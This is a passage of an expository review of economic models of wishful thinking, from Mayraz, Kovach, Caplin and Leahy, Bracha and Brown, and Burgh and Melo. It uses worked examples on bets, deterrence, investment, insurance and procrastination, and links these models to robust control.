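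The result is the same bell curve, shifted by k × a × σ². Suppose she expects a price of £100 with a standard deviation σ of £10, her coefficient k is 1, and she gains a = 0.05 for each pound the price rises. Her forecast then rises by 1 × 0.05 × 100 = £5, to £105. Someone who had bet the same amount on a fall would forecast £95. Doubling her holding would raise her forecast to £110. Doubling the standard deviation instead would raise it to £120, because the variance quadruples. Her forecast is too high in each case, but its spread is correct.

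The expression doesn't include the losses from being wrong. Offered a prize for accuracy, the shareholder would still forecast £105, unless the prize led her to look for more information and so reduced the variance. Mayraz concludes that wishful thinking may be just as strong in high-stakes decisions, and cites his own experiment on price forecasts in support. In earlier economists' models, by contrast, people choose pleasant beliefs but hold back when mistakes would lead to large losses. Burgh and Melo find a similar tilt by penalising departures from the prior.

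The formula includes the stakes, and racetrack betting offers a test of their effect. Stevick, Martin and Showalter (1991), in *Importance of Decision and Postdecision Dissonance*, repeated the well-known study of horse bettors with 129 people at a track in Charleston, West Virginia. Some recorded their confidence shortly before betting and others immediately afterwards. Those who had already bet were more confident, as the tilt implies, but people who had bet more than $5 were not significantly more confident than people who had bet less. This is slightly awkward for the formula, since even unbiased people would be expected to bet more on horses they think will win. However, the sample was small, the division at $5 was crude, and the larger bets may have come from richer people, to whom the money mattered less.

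### Punishment that deters less

Mayraz applies the formula to criminals. Someone who lives by crime gets 0 if she stays free and −c if the police catch her. A job at McDonald's would give her −b either way, where b is smaller than c. Because she already has an interest in staying free, the odds she assigns to capture are multiplied by e^(−k × c). A longer sentence therefore makes prison worse but also makes it seem less likely to her. The following numbers illustrate this for someone with a coefficient of 1.

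| Chance of capture | Punishment, c | Expected loss, unbiased | Expected loss as she sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

If the job costs her 0.12, she gives up crime when the punishment is 1 but carries on when it is 2. Doubling the chance of capture, unlike doubling the punishment, strengthens deterrence. Harsher sentences eventually weaken deterrence for any optimistic criminal, because the exponential shrinks faster than c grows.

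Criminologists have indeed found that the threat of a long sentence does little to deter crime. *Five Things About Deterrence*, a summary from the US National Institute of Justice, ranks the certainty of punishment above its severity as a deterrent. *Reconceptualising the effectiveness of sentencing*, a review for the Sentencing Council of England and Wales, finds no robust evidence that more severe sentences deter more. But optimism is only one possible reason. Another, mentioned in the review *Deterrence*, is that getting caught brings informal penalties such as other people's disapproval. If those penalties are much the same for a short sentence as for a long one, even an unbiased criminal would care more about whether she is caught than about how long she serves.

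The result also depends on which facts the criminal can be optimistic about. Mayraz assumes that she knows the sentence and has to guess the chance of capture. He points out that if she knew the chance and had to guess the sentence, better policing, rather than a harsher sentence, would increase her bias. The result applies only to people who are already criminals, because someone who has never broken the law has no stake in whether criminals get caught. A harsher sentence deters her in the usual way.

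### An investor who keeps buying

A stake can also reinforce itself. Mayraz considers an investor with logarithmic utility who can invest any share of her wealth in an asset that doubles the money in a good state and loses it all in a bad one. If her probability for the good state is q, her best share to invest is 2q − 1. Suppose the unbiased probability is 0.6 and her coefficient is 1. She starts with no stake, so her probability is unbiased and she invests 20 per cent.

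She will now be one and a half times as rich in the good state as in the bad. With logarithmic utility and a coefficient of 1, that ratio multiplies her odds, which go from 3:2 to 9:4. At the new probability of 0.69 she would like to invest 38 per cent. By the unbiased probabilities, the original 20 per cent was the best share, and 38 per cent is hardly better than investing nothing. With a coefficient of 2 she would raise the share to 54 per cent, which is worse than investing nothing. Mayraz suggests that investors who know they have this bias might commit to never revising their portfolio, although they would then be unable to react to real news.

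Mayraz lets her revise only once. If she kept revising, the outcome would depend on whether her coefficient was below 1, a number that has a definite meaning in this example because logarithmic utility fixes the unit. With a coefficient of 0.5, each increase in her log-odds is half the size of the one before, and she settles at 38 per cent. With a coefficient of 1 or more, the increases never shrink, and she ends up with nearly everything she owns in the asset.

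Kovach cites a field study that fits this pattern, in which employees held far too much of their employer's stock, at a cost of almost 20 per cent of their retirement income. When their part of a company became a separate firm, they tended to buy more of the new firm's stock. Inertia would explain why they kept what they had but not why they bought more. Loyalty might explain the buying, and so might a sincere but mistaken belief that they knew the business better than the market did.

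### What oil shares do to the choice of a car

Mayraz starts with a rule for beliefs and derives choices from it, whereas Kovach starts with preferences. He supposes we know what a person would prefer if she held nothing and what she would prefer given each thing she might hold, and he asks which patterns in those preferences amount to wishful thinking.

The buyer who liked the electric car until she inherited oil shares illustrates his axiom. Her shares and the petrol car both do better if new environmental rules never arrive, so the petrol car is roughly a bet against the rules and the electric car is roughly a bet on them. Suppose that, with nothing at stake, she prefers a bet on event A to a bet on event B with a prize no larger. Under the axiom, she must still prefer the bet on A if what she now holds pays at least as well throughout A as anywhere in B. The inheritance may therefore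 move her from the electric car to the petrol one, but the axiom forbids the opposite switch, which is the one she would make if she were hedging her oil shares.

Kovach also assumes that, whatever she holds, she maximises expected utility with some set of probabilities. He then proves that her probabilities have the form

P_h(s) = δ_h(u(h(s))) × p(s),

where δ_h is an increasing function, so that states get more extra weight the better they are for her. The function may be quite different for each thing she might hold, which leaves the general model rather loose. Kovach therefore develops two stricter versions.

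In the first, the consequential distortion, the same increasing function of the payoffs applies whatever she holds, apart from the rescaling. Mayraz's optimist is the case where that function is exponential. Kovach's version also covers someone who doesn't distort her beliefs as long as the payoffs are moderate. It excludes pessimists, though he says a small change to the axiom would include them.

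In the other version, the best-case binary distortion, only the states where her holding pays the most gain weight. She mixes her unbiased probabilities with those she would have if she were sure that one of those best states was true. Suppose there are three equally likely states in which she gets 2, 1 and 0. A tilt with a coefficient of 1 gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while an even mixture gives about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. Both distortions make the best state equally likely, but only the tilt makes the middle state more likely than the worst.

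Kovach shows that essentially only an unbiased person fits both versions. This is because, with three states, the best-case rule lets the probability of a payoff of 1 rise relative to that of a payoff of 0 depending on whether a higher payoff is possible, and the consequential rule cannot allow this. A bet with only two states can't distinguish the rules, because any shift in belief towards the better state fits both.

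This kind of belief resembles status quo bias, the tendency to stick with what one has. In the usual economic models of that bias, what a person holds rules out some alternatives but doesn't change how she ranks the rest. A wishful thinker may instead give up what she has for something worse. In one of Kovach's examples, a person holds an act that pays 0.75 in one state and 0.25 in another, each with an unbiased probability of 1/2. Holding it raises her probability for the first state to 0.75. She is then offered an act that pays 0.9 in the first state and nothing in the second. She would have refused it before, since it was worth 0.45 and her own act 0.5. But she still holds her raised belief in the first state, where the new act pays more. The new act is therefore worth 0.675 to her and her own 0.625, so she swaps.

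The same reasoning bears on the familiar puzzle of why people ask more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. The elder sister would want 0.66 to give up the standard bet, while the younger would have to be paid 0.2 to accept it. In Kovach's model, such a gap arises only for things with uncertain payoffs, because the owner of something like a coffee mug has nothing to be hopeful about. He cites experiments that found a gap for lottery tickets but none for mugs.

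He also works out what happens when two wishful thinkers trade. One will have 80 per cent of all the goods in state A and 20 per cent in state B, and the other will have the reverse. The states are equally likely, both traders have logarithmic utility, and the total quantity of goods is the same in both states, so they could insure each other completely.

| Coefficient of both traders | What the first trader holds in A and in B after trading |
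|---|---|
| 0 | 50% and 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% and 33% |
| 1 | 80% and 20% (they don't trade) |
| 2 | 94% and 6% |

The prices are the same in all four rows, so an economist who looked only at prices would think the market was working perfectly. These figures assume that the traders' beliefs depend on their initial holdings. If they update their beliefs and trade again, those with a coefficient below 1 gradually move towards full insurance, while those with a coefficient above 1 move towards more and more extreme holdings, much as the investor did. Kovach finds endless escalation implausible and thinks beliefs must adjust slowly or something else must limit their trading.

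### When the choice is its own stake

The elder sister inherited her bet, but most people choose their stakes, and may start hoping as soon as they have decided. Mayraz admits that people's plans make his 2011 model hard to apply. If two people own the same shares, one who plans to sell next month will be optimistic about next month, and one who is saving for old age will be optimistic about the next thirty years, but an outsider can see only the shares and not the plans.

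His 2008 version adds the plan to the model. Her beliefs tilt in the same way, but the act that tilts them is the one she has resolved to choose.

The younger sister now holds no stake and has a coefficient of 1. If she decides to take the standard bet, she thinks the good state 0.83 likely, and the bet is worth 0.66 to her. If she decides to refuse, she stays at 0.4, where the bet is worth −0.2. Each decision looks clearly right once she has made it, so both are self-supporting, although only refusing is right by the unbiased probabilities. Taking the bet becomes self-supporting once her optimism raises the probability of the good state above one half, which requires a coefficient of only about 0.2.

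The prediction is definite only when the bet is good by unbiased standards, which means that the loss L is below 2/3. Refusing then looks wrong even to someone who has settled on it, so an optimist has to accept. Above 2/3, refusing is always self-supporting. For someone with a coefficient of 1, accepting is too, however large the loss. For a weaker optimist with a coefficient of 0.2, accepting a bet that loses 2 is not self-supporting, but accepting one that loses 20 is, because so large a loss gives her an overwhelming reason to believe in the good state. It is hard to believe that anyone would happily commit to a bet because its loss was ten times bigger. Either the exponential fails for large stakes or the coefficient does not stay constant. Mayraz himself calls the 2011 model, which has the same formula, "surely too simple to be empirically correct".

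When both choices are self-supporting, the formula alone doesn't determine which one a person makes. Mayraz suggests imagining that she leans towards an option before settling on it. If the younger sister leans one-fifth of the way towards the bet, so that she has a fifth of its gains and losses in mind, she puts the probability of the good state at about 0.5 and is indifferent. If she leans slightly further, the bet looks attractive and she leans further still, but if she leans slightly less, she drifts back to refusing. Mayraz proves that an optimist's balance points are always unstable in this way, and that she has at least one self-supporting choice from any finite list of options. Which one she reaches may depend on who spoke to her first. For example, a seller who gave her slightly more than a fifth of the bet free could count on selling her the rest.

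The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's model of people who hate losses also allows several self-supporting choices. They narrow these down by assuming that a person picks the one with the highest expected utility. Mayraz says he cannot do the same, because utility in his model only represents what a person prefers given a particular act, and comparing it across acts is meaningless. So the more optimistic people are, the less his model rules out. When the options depend on unrelated events, a sufficiently strong optimist could settle on any option whose best possible result beats what she expects from the others.

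She could even settle on a plainly inferior option. The gentler bet described earlier gains 1 and loses only 0.5. If both bets depend on the same event, she will never choose the standard bet over the gentler one, because any belief that makes one look better does the same for the other. But if the gentler bet depends on a different event, also with a probability of 0.4, her optimism about the standard bet doesn't raise the value of the gentler one. Once she has settled on the standard bet, she values it at 0.66 and the gentler bet at 0.1. She therefore keeps the standard bet, although it has the same chance of winning and twice the loss.

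Mayraz notes that tossing a coin does not help the pessimist who cannot settle on either option. She may be content with an even chance of each, but as soon as the coin picks one she will want the other. She would have to commit herself in advance, for instance by letting a friend decide.

Even an observer who knows that the younger sister's beliefs follow her final choice cannot tell from a refusal whether she is optimistic. But if she accepts the standard bet, she is biased, provided that 0.4 is her unbiased probability. The 2008 model does predict how beliefs will differ after the choice. Two people with the same information and the same coefficient may choose differently, and each will then be sure that the other has made a mistake.

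Racetrack studies give some indication of whether deciding on a bet is enough to raise a person's confidence or whether the person has to hold the bet. In the original study and in Stevick and colleagues' repetition, people who had just paid for a bet were more confident than people about to place one. Most of those about to bet had presumably picked their horse, so if picking were enough, the two groups should have been about equally confident. The difference favours the version in which beliefs follow what a person already holds, unless many of the people still waiting to bet had not made up their minds.

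## Beliefs fitted to each option at a cost

In Mayraz's model, decision makers' beliefs are tilted by their stake in the outcome, without their ever weighing up whether to be optimistic. In *Wishful Thinking*, which shares its title with a paper by Mayraz, Caplin and Leahy (2019) instead treat optimism as something a person enjoys but must give something up to have.

The enjoyment is anticipatory utility, the pleasure or dread she feels now because of what she expects later. Caplin and Leahy take a strong view of it from the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons, who thought that people care about the future only because thinking about it affects how they feel now. If that is true of her, she has a reason to expect good things. But she can't believe just anything, because some beliefs are harder to keep up than others. In one of Caplin and Leahy's examples, Americans can dream of their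 team winning the World Cup only until it is knocked out.

For each option, she finds the belief that maximizes her anticipatory utility minus the cost of holding it. She then picks the option for which this difference is largest. Her belief therefore depends on the option she is considering.

### What it costs to believe something

Caplin and Leahy base the cost on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard statistical measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. If p is her unbiased belief and P the belief she adopts, it is

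D(P, p) = Σ P(s) × ln[P(s) ÷ p(s)].

The divergence is zero when the two beliefs agree and positive otherwise. In the standard bet, raising the probability of the good state from 0.4 to 0.6 gives a divergence of 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 0.08. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.83, about twice as far, gives a divergence of 0.39, nearly five times as large.

Steiner, Robson and Samuelson (2022), in *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth*, interpret these numbers using the theory of rare events. If you repeatedly draw a ball from a bag in which 40 per cent are white, putting each one back, then over a long run the chance that 60 per cent of the draws have been white shrinks by about 8 per cent with every further draw. The chance that 83 per cent have been white shrinks by about a third. The divergence is this rate of shrinkage, so it is large for a belief that experience would very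 rarely bear out.

The cost is D(P, p) ÷ k, where k measures how easily she can distort her beliefs. Caplin and Leahy expect k to be tiny for the toss of a coin she knows is fair, and larger where the evidence is open to dispute. They treat the unbiased belief as a disinterested expert's. Where experts disagree, as in much of macroeconomics, it could be the orthodox view, and the cost would be the difficulty of siding with a dissenter. They don't model how she changes her mind, although selective memory or attention could explain it. They also leave out the bad decisions that optimism leads to, which other economists treat as the main limit on it.

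### Finding the best belief

For an act f, she chooses P to maximise

Σ P(s) × u(f(s)) − D(P, p) ÷ k.

Suppose there are two states, and she moves a small amount of probability from the bad one to the good one. Her anticipatory utility rises by that amount times the difference in payoff between the states. Her cost rises by that amount times the distance her log-odds have already moved from their unbiased value, divided by k. She keeps moving probability until the two increases are equal, which happens when her log-odds have moved by k times the difference in payoff. This is the exponential tilt again, with the ease of distortion k as her coefficient of optimism.

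With any number of states, setting the derivative for each P(s) to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to one, gives

ln[P(s) ÷ p(s)] = k × u(f(s)) − c,

where c is the same for every state. Taking exponentials and rescaling gives

P_f(s) = p(s) × e^(k × u(f(s))) ÷ Z, with Z = Σ p(t) × e^(k × u(f(t))),

and c turns out to be ln Z. To find what the act is worth to her, put k × u(f(s)) − ln Z in place of the logarithm in the cost. The cost becomes her anticipatory utility minus (1 ÷ k) × ln Z. Subtracting it from her anticipatory utility leaves

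V(f) = (1 ÷ k) × ln Σ p(s) × e^(k × u(f(s))).

So she takes the exponential of k times each payoff, averages the results with her unbiased probabilities, takes the logarithm and divides by k. When k is close to zero, the result is close to ordinary expected utility, and as k grows it approaches the best payoff the act could give. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, includes a short proof of the same identity for a pessimist. Applied to the optimist, the proof shows that any other belief yields a value below V(f), and that the gap equals its divergence from the tilted belief, divided by k. Steiner and colleagues point out that an unbiased person with a different utility function would make the same choices, which makes this sort of optimism hard to detect.

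The tilt looks so much like learning because Bayes' rule solves the same problem, with the logarithm of how likely the evidence is in each state replacing k times the payoff. A person who updates correctly makes the evidence as unsurprising as she can without moving too far from her earlier beliefs.

### Taking the bet

For someone with a coefficient of 1, the standard bet looks like this under four different beliefs.

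| Probability she gives the good state | Anticipatory utility | Cost of the belief | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The bet is worth at most 0.27 to her. Refusing pays nothing in either state, so optimism can't raise its value above 0, and she takes the bet.

The younger of Mayraz's two sisters has the same coefficient but refuses the bet, because she judges it by the belief she already has, which is still 0.4. Caplin and Leahy's decision maker instead judges the bet by how she would feel if she took it.

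In the case shown in the table's last row, no loss is large enough to make a person refuse the bet. Being certain of the good state costs her 0.92, and if she is certain, she doesn't expect to lose anything, however large L is. She can therefore always get a net value of at least 0.08. Her best belief always stops short of certainty but approaches it as L grows. With a coefficient of 0.5, certainty would cost 1.83, which is more than she could win, and she accepts only if L is below about 1.13, compared with 2/3 for an unbiased person.

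It is hard to believe that anyone would risk an unlimited loss for a 40 per cent chance of a modest gain. The result depends on this particular cost function, which gives certainty a finite cost. In their 2024 paper, Burgh and Melo allow many others, including the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the two beliefs swapped. Swapping them makes the cost of certainty infinite, and a person with a coefficient of 1 then refuses the bet once L exceeds about 2.15. But the swapped version also gives believing in the impossible a low cost. In Burgh and Melo's example, a person who would get 4 in a state with an unbiased probability of zero, and nothing otherwise, gives that state a probability of 3/4. They suggest that this might describe some buyers of dubious cryptocurrencies, who ignore the experts altogether.

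Counting the cost of belief removes some of the odder results of earlier models. The optimist at the start preferred the standard bet to the gentler one, which loses only 0.5. With the cost of her beliefs counted, the standard bet is worth 0.27 to her and the gentler one 0.37, so she sensibly chooses the gentler one. Raising a payoff never lowers V(f), so she will never prefer an act that is worse in some states and better in none. For the same reason, she won't accept a bet that could lose 20 after refusing the same bet with a loss of 2, as a weak optimist might in Mayraz's 2008 model.

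The cost also means that Caplin and Leahy's decision maker needs a higher coefficient to take the bet. In Mayraz's 2008 model, taking the standard bet is self-supporting if the coefficient is above about 0.2, while she needs about 0.41, twice as much. At exactly that coefficient, she believes the good state has a probability of 0.6 and anticipates a gain of 0.2, but maintaining the belief costs her the same amount.

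### Putting things off

Caplin and Leahy use the model to explain procrastination. Suppose a chore would cost a person 1 if she did it today. If she waits, there is an even chance that she will be free tomorrow, when it would cost 0.5. If she is busy tomorrow, she must do it the day after at a cost of 2. Waiting costs 1.25 on average, so an unbiased person does the chore today.

An optimist with a coefficient of 1 gives being free a weight of 0.5 × e^(−0.5) = 0.303 and being busy a weight of 0.5 × e^(−2) = 0.068. When she considers waiting, she therefore thinks she has an 82 per cent chance of being free, and the expected cost of waiting seems to be only 0.77. This is less than the cost of 1 today, so Caplin and Leahy conclude that she waits.

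They are right that she waits, but their comparison leaves out her cost of believing that she will probably be free, which is about 0.22. With that included, waiting costs 0.992 and doing the chore now costs 1, so she only narrowly prefers to wait. She would do the chore today if the chance of being free were 49 per cent instead of 50, or if her coefficient were 0.95 instead of 1.

The general point holds even though the margin is thin. She is drawn to waiting because its cost is uncertain, which leaves her room for hope. Caplin and Leahy apply this to a study of gyms by Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier. People with monthly memberships would have saved money by paying per visit, and they were slower to leave than people with annual memberships, which don't renew automatically. On Caplin and Leahy's account, the members knew what they would do with a free evening but overestimated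 how often they would have one. Forgetfulness or weak will could also explain these figures. Caplin and Leahy also cite a more telling experiment, which varied the stake itself. People underestimated how long a task would take by more when they had an incentive to finish early.

### When she doesn't see it coming

So far, we have assumed that the person knows her belief will follow her choice and takes both the pleasure and the cost into account. This is a demanding assumption. In the cold-water experiment, the students who took most comfort from their results were those who denied having tried to change them. Caplin and Leahy therefore also consider a naive person, who chooses by her current belief and doesn't realise that it will shift once she has chosen.

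A naive person with no existing stake refuses the standard bet, because at the unbiased probability of 0.4 it is worth −0.2. She also does her chore today, so the explanation of procrastination depends on foresight. But she will take the standard bet if someone offers her the gentler one first. The gentler bet is worth 0.1 to her at the unbiased probability, so she accepts it. Her probability for the good state then rises to 0.75, which makes the standard bet worth 0.5. Caplin and Leahy connect this with the salesman's foot-in-the-door technique of asking for something small before asking for something big.

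The naive person is in effect the decision maker in Mayraz's 2011 model, whose beliefs depend on what she already has. Caplin and Leahy therefore explain the endowment effect, the gap between the prices owners ask and the prices buyers offer, much as Kovach does.

### Reading the evidence hopefully

In the model so far, her belief stays tied to what an unbiased person would think given all the evidence. An uninformative report doesn't change it, and news that lowers the unbiased probability of a state lowers hers too. Caplin and Leahy's second model instead lets her distort each piece of evidence as it arrives. When she gets a report, she can exaggerate how likely such a report would be in the good state and play down how likely it would be in the bad one. She then uses these distorted likelihoods to update her existing belief by Bayes' rule, without further error. The divergence between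 her likelihoods and the true ones reduces her utility.

This model has no simple formula for belief, but its equations are easy to solve numerically. Suppose a woman holds the standard bet and reads a report that was 50 per cent likely to appear in either state, so it is worthless as evidence. If k is 0.25, she treats the report as if it were 56 per cent likely to appear in the good state and 43 per cent likely in the bad one. Her probability for the good state rises from 0.4 to 0.46. A second worthless report raises it to 0.53, so the bet now looks favorable to her.

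A man who holds the reversed bet and reads the first report moves the other way, from 0.4 to a little under 0.35. The two agreed before they read it and disagree afterwards, and each has reasoned correctly from a slanted reading. Caplin and Leahy show that people who start on opposite sides can each grow more confident after seeing the same evidence, and that this is most likely when the evidence is ambiguous and the stakes are high.

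This is hard to tell apart from ordinary confirmation bias, in which people favor whatever they already believe, because past hopes have usually shaped present beliefs. Caplin and Leahy cite a study that separated the two. All the parents in it said that care at home was better for children than day care, but some had chosen day care for their own. Those parents were more impressed by research that favored day care, so their reading of the evidence followed their stake in the answer rather than their stated belief.

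The second model sets no limit on how far her beliefs can drift. If her stake stays the same, she slants one report after another and may end up far from anything an unbiased person would accept. Caplin and Leahy suggest that people might reason like this from day to day and occasionally take stock as in the first model.

Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, reproduce confirmation bias and polarisation in computer simulations of a related model. Their cost is also a Kullback-Leibler divergence, but it measures the distance from the person's own earlier beliefs. They interpret it as the mental work of changing one's mind, and they count acceptance by friends among the benefits of a belief. In their model, a person may therefore keep a belief that gives her no pleasure, simply because revising it would take effort.

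### Two processes in one mind

Caplin and Leahy's decision maker chooses her act and her belief together, with a single aim. Bracha and Brown assign the two choices to separate mental processes. A "rational" process picks the act with the highest expected utility, taking her perception of the risk as given. An "emotional" process picks the perception of risk, taking the act as given, and balances the pleasure of a belief against its mental cost. They explain this cost as the effort of searching one's memory for supporting reasons. They model the two processes as players in a game and look for its Nash equilibria, the pairs of act and belief in which neither process would do better by changing its choice alone.

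With a coefficient of 1 and the Kullback-Leibler cost, the standard bet has two such pairs. She can take the bet and give the good state a probability of 0.83, or refuse it and keep that probability at 0.4. These are the self-supporting choices of Mayraz's 2008 model. If she could take any fraction of the bet, a third pair would exist at about one-fifth of it, where Mayraz's leaning optimist was indifferent. Bracha and Brown prove that their model of insurance, where people can buy any amount of cover, always has an odd number of equilibria.

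Caplin and Leahy's decision maker always ends up with the best pair because she compares net values. Here she takes the bet, since its net value is 0.27 and that of refusing is 0. Bracha and Brown's decision maker may end up refusing it. She may also end up taking a bet that Caplin and Leahy's would refuse. With a coefficient of 0.3, taking the bet is an equilibrium even though its net value is −0.05, which is less than the 0 from refusing.

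Which equilibrium she reaches may depend on what she thinks about first. Bracha and Brown expect people who first consider the chance of an accident to be more optimistic, and to buy less insurance, than people who first consider how much insurance to buy. Suppose the premium is higher than the risk justifies. Even an unbiased person would then leave part of the possible loss uncovered. But a person with some loss uncovered has a motive to believe the accident won't happen. Once she believes it, she wants less cover, which strengthens that motive. She settles on less insurance than an unbiased person would buy. If the premium exactly matches the risk, full cover and an unbiased belief form an equilibrium, because someone who is fully insured gains nothing from optimism.

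The same feedback can make warnings backfire. A campaign that emphasizes how bad a crash would be pushes the rational process towards buying more cover and the emotional process towards denying the danger. If the second effect is stronger, people buy less. This resembles Mayraz's argument about longer prison sentences. Bracha and Brown cite consumer research in which frightening messages about smoking led people to discount the threat. But the prediction is about partial cover. If a person can only insure fully or not at all, and chooses in Caplin and Leahy's way, a bigger possible loss always makes going without insurance less attractive.

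### Leaving out the bad states

With the Kullback-Leibler cost, a person never fully rules out a state that an unbiased person thinks possible. The last bit of probability on a bad state lowers her anticipatory utility very little, and the cost of removing it would exceed the gain. Burgh and Melo show that other costs let her rule out bad states completely. One such cost is the squared difference between her probability and the unbiased probability of each state, divided by the unbiased probability and summed over states. They apply it to three acts and two equally likely states.

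| Act | Payoff in the first state | Payoff in the second state | Probability she gives the first state | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the first state | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Play safe | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Bet on the second state | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

She is certain of winning whichever bet she considers. This belief costs her 1, which leaves each bet with a net value of 3. She is therefore indifferent between either bet and a safe 3, although each bet is worth only 2 by the unbiased probabilities. She is certain of one state when she thinks about one bet and of the opposite state when she thinks about the other. Burgh and Melo compare this to the way people's political beliefs line up with how they vote.

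Burgh and Melo (2025), in *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking*, take the idea further with a cost that has a threshold. The agent can raise the probability of any state at no cost by a factor of up to 1 ÷ (1 − α), where α lies between 0 and 1, but she can't raise it any further. She therefore puts as much probability as she can on her best state, then on the next best, until there is none left for the worst ones. The value of an act becomes the average of its best outcomes, with the worst share α of the probability left out. If α is 0.5, she averages over the better half of what could happen.

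In the standard bet, an α of 0.5 doubles the probability of the good state to 0.8. The bet is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and she would accept it with any loss below 4. If α is 0.6 or more, she ignores the bad state and accepts the bet however large the loss. In this model, her belief depends on which state is better for her, but not on how much better. A larger loss therefore seems just as likely to her as a smaller one, whereas with the Kullback-Leibler cost it seems less likely.

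### Uncertainty and long shots

An unbiased person whose payoffs are in units of utility doesn't care how spread out they are, as long as the average is the same. Someone who fits her beliefs to each option does care, because she can play up the good outcomes and play down the bad ones. For small k, the value formula is approximately

mean + (k ÷ 2) × variance + (k² ÷ 6) × third moment.

The third moment is the average cubed difference from the mean. It is positive when an act has a small chance of an unusually good result, as a lottery ticket does, and negative when it has a small chance of a disaster. The three bets below all have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 but differ in their third moment.

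| Bet | Kullback-Leibler cost, coefficient of 1 | Ignores the worst half | Ignores the worst nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of gaining 3, otherwise loses 1/3 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Even chance of gaining or losing 1 | 0.43 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% chance of gaining 1/3, otherwise loses 3 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Every optimist in the table prefers any of these bets to nothing. An optimist with the Kullback-Leibler cost likes the long shot best, and so does one who ignores all but the best tenth of outcomes. Burgh and Melo emphasise this taste for skewness, but an optimist who ignores only the worst half of outcomes prefers the even bet, because most of what remains of the long shot is a small loss. With the squared-difference cost, an optimist values an act at its mean plus a multiple of its variance, provided the cost is high enough that she doesn't rule out any state. Skewness then doesn't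 matter, and she likes all three bets equally.

Starting a business is a long shot of this kind. Caplin and Leahy cite an estimate that the median entrepreneur earns 35 per cent less than they could in a job. They also cite a calculation that the prospect of these very uneven rewards is worth almost nothing to a moderately cautious founder backed by venture capital. But people may start companies because they enjoy being their own boss, which involves no wishful thinking.

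She would often prefer not to know, because she needs uncertainty to hope. Suppose she has taken the standard bet. If she finds out the result at once, her average payoff by the unbiased probabilities is −0.2. If she stays in suspense, she can enjoy a net value of 0.27 in the meantime. Caplin and Leahy derive a general preference for finding out later. Burgh and Melo mention people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and incurable illness, who decline a test that would tell them whether they will get it. Optimism is one possible reason, though pessimistic people might also not want their fears confirmed.

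News can also lead an optimist to trade with an unbiased person. Caplin and Leahy give an example with four equally likely states. One asset pays 6, 2, 2 and 2 in these states and the other pays 4, 4, 3 and 1, so an unbiased trader values both at 3. An optimist with a coefficient of 1 values the first at 4.67 and the second at 3.50, and so prefers to hold the first. Then both traders learn that the state is the third or the fourth. The first asset now pays 2 for certain, and the second pays either 3 or 1. The optimist now wants to swap the first asset for the second, and the unbiased trader, who values both at 2, has no reason to refuse. They could still trade if only the optimist had seen the news, because the unbiased trader could infer it from the offer and still be willing to swap. In standard theory, people who differ only in their information have no reason to trade with each other.

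### The same formula for the cautious

Economists already used almost the same formula to describe caution. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a theory of robust control for people who have a model of the world but worry that it is wrong. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) uses the same divergence, there called relative entropy, to limit which errors such a person worries about. The paper describes her problem as a game against a malevolent nature. She chooses an act, and nature chooses the probabilities that make it turn out worst, but incurs a cost for moving away from her model.

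Nature minimises her expected utility plus the cost, where Caplin and Leahy's optimist maximises her expected utility minus the cost. Changing the sign of k turns one problem into the other. The value of an act becomes

−(1 ÷ k) × ln Σ p(s) × e^(−k × u(f(s))),

and the probabilities tilt towards the bad states. With a k of 1, the cautious person treats the good state in the standard bet as if its probability were 0.08, values the bet at −0.58, and would accept it only if L were below about 0.35. She may not actually believe that the good state is so unlikely. The tilted probabilities can be a precaution, a way to find acts that will turn out tolerably well even if her model is wrong.

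Wishful thinking and robust control, which Hashidate calls two faces of one identity, can rank bets in the same order. The cautious person values the three bets in the last table at −0.23, −0.43 and −0.98, so she would rather have nothing than any of them. But her ranking matches that of the optimist with the Kullback-Leibler cost, because she especially fears a small chance of disaster. A preference for one skewed bet over another is therefore not enough to identify an optimist.

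Caplin and Leahy accept that people are not always optimistic. In their view, caution helps to explain asset prices, in particular why shares have paid so much more than safe bonds, while optimism seems to fit entrepreneurs and people who take out payday loans. These loans cost about 18 per cent for two weeks, and borrowers tend to expect to pay them off sooner than they do. In one of Caplin and Leahy's models, optimists expect to earn more in future, so they save less and end up poorer. This could explain the difference, because other people then hold most of the wealth and have most of the influence on prices.

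Bracha and Brown suggest that people tend to be cautious when they know nothing about the chances, and optimistic when they have some information and some freedom in how to interpret it. They cite experiments by Chip Heath and Amos Tversky in which people who felt knowledgeable about a subject preferred betting on their own judgement to betting on a chance event they considered equally likely, and even paid extra to do so. If Bracha and Brown are right, the same person might refuse a bet on the color of a ball from an unfamiliar urn but accept an equally poor bet on a horse she has followed all season.

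## Optimism limited by the bad choices it leads to

A belief can also harm a person through the choices it leads her to make. A worker may find it effortless to believe that a solvent is harmless, but she will be worse off if she therefore leaves her mask in the locker. Some economists assume that a person can believe whatever she likes but will act on it, so the harm from bad choices is the only limit on her optimism.

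### Fear and safety equipment

The idea goes back to Akerlof and Dickens's 1982 paper, *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance*. In its model, workers first decide whether to take a dangerous job, knowing the true risk and foreseeing how their beliefs will change. Once in the job they feel afraid, and they can reduce the fear by coming to believe the job is safer than it is. When safety equipment later becomes available, they buy it only if it seems worth the price given their new beliefs, though accidents still happen at the true rate.

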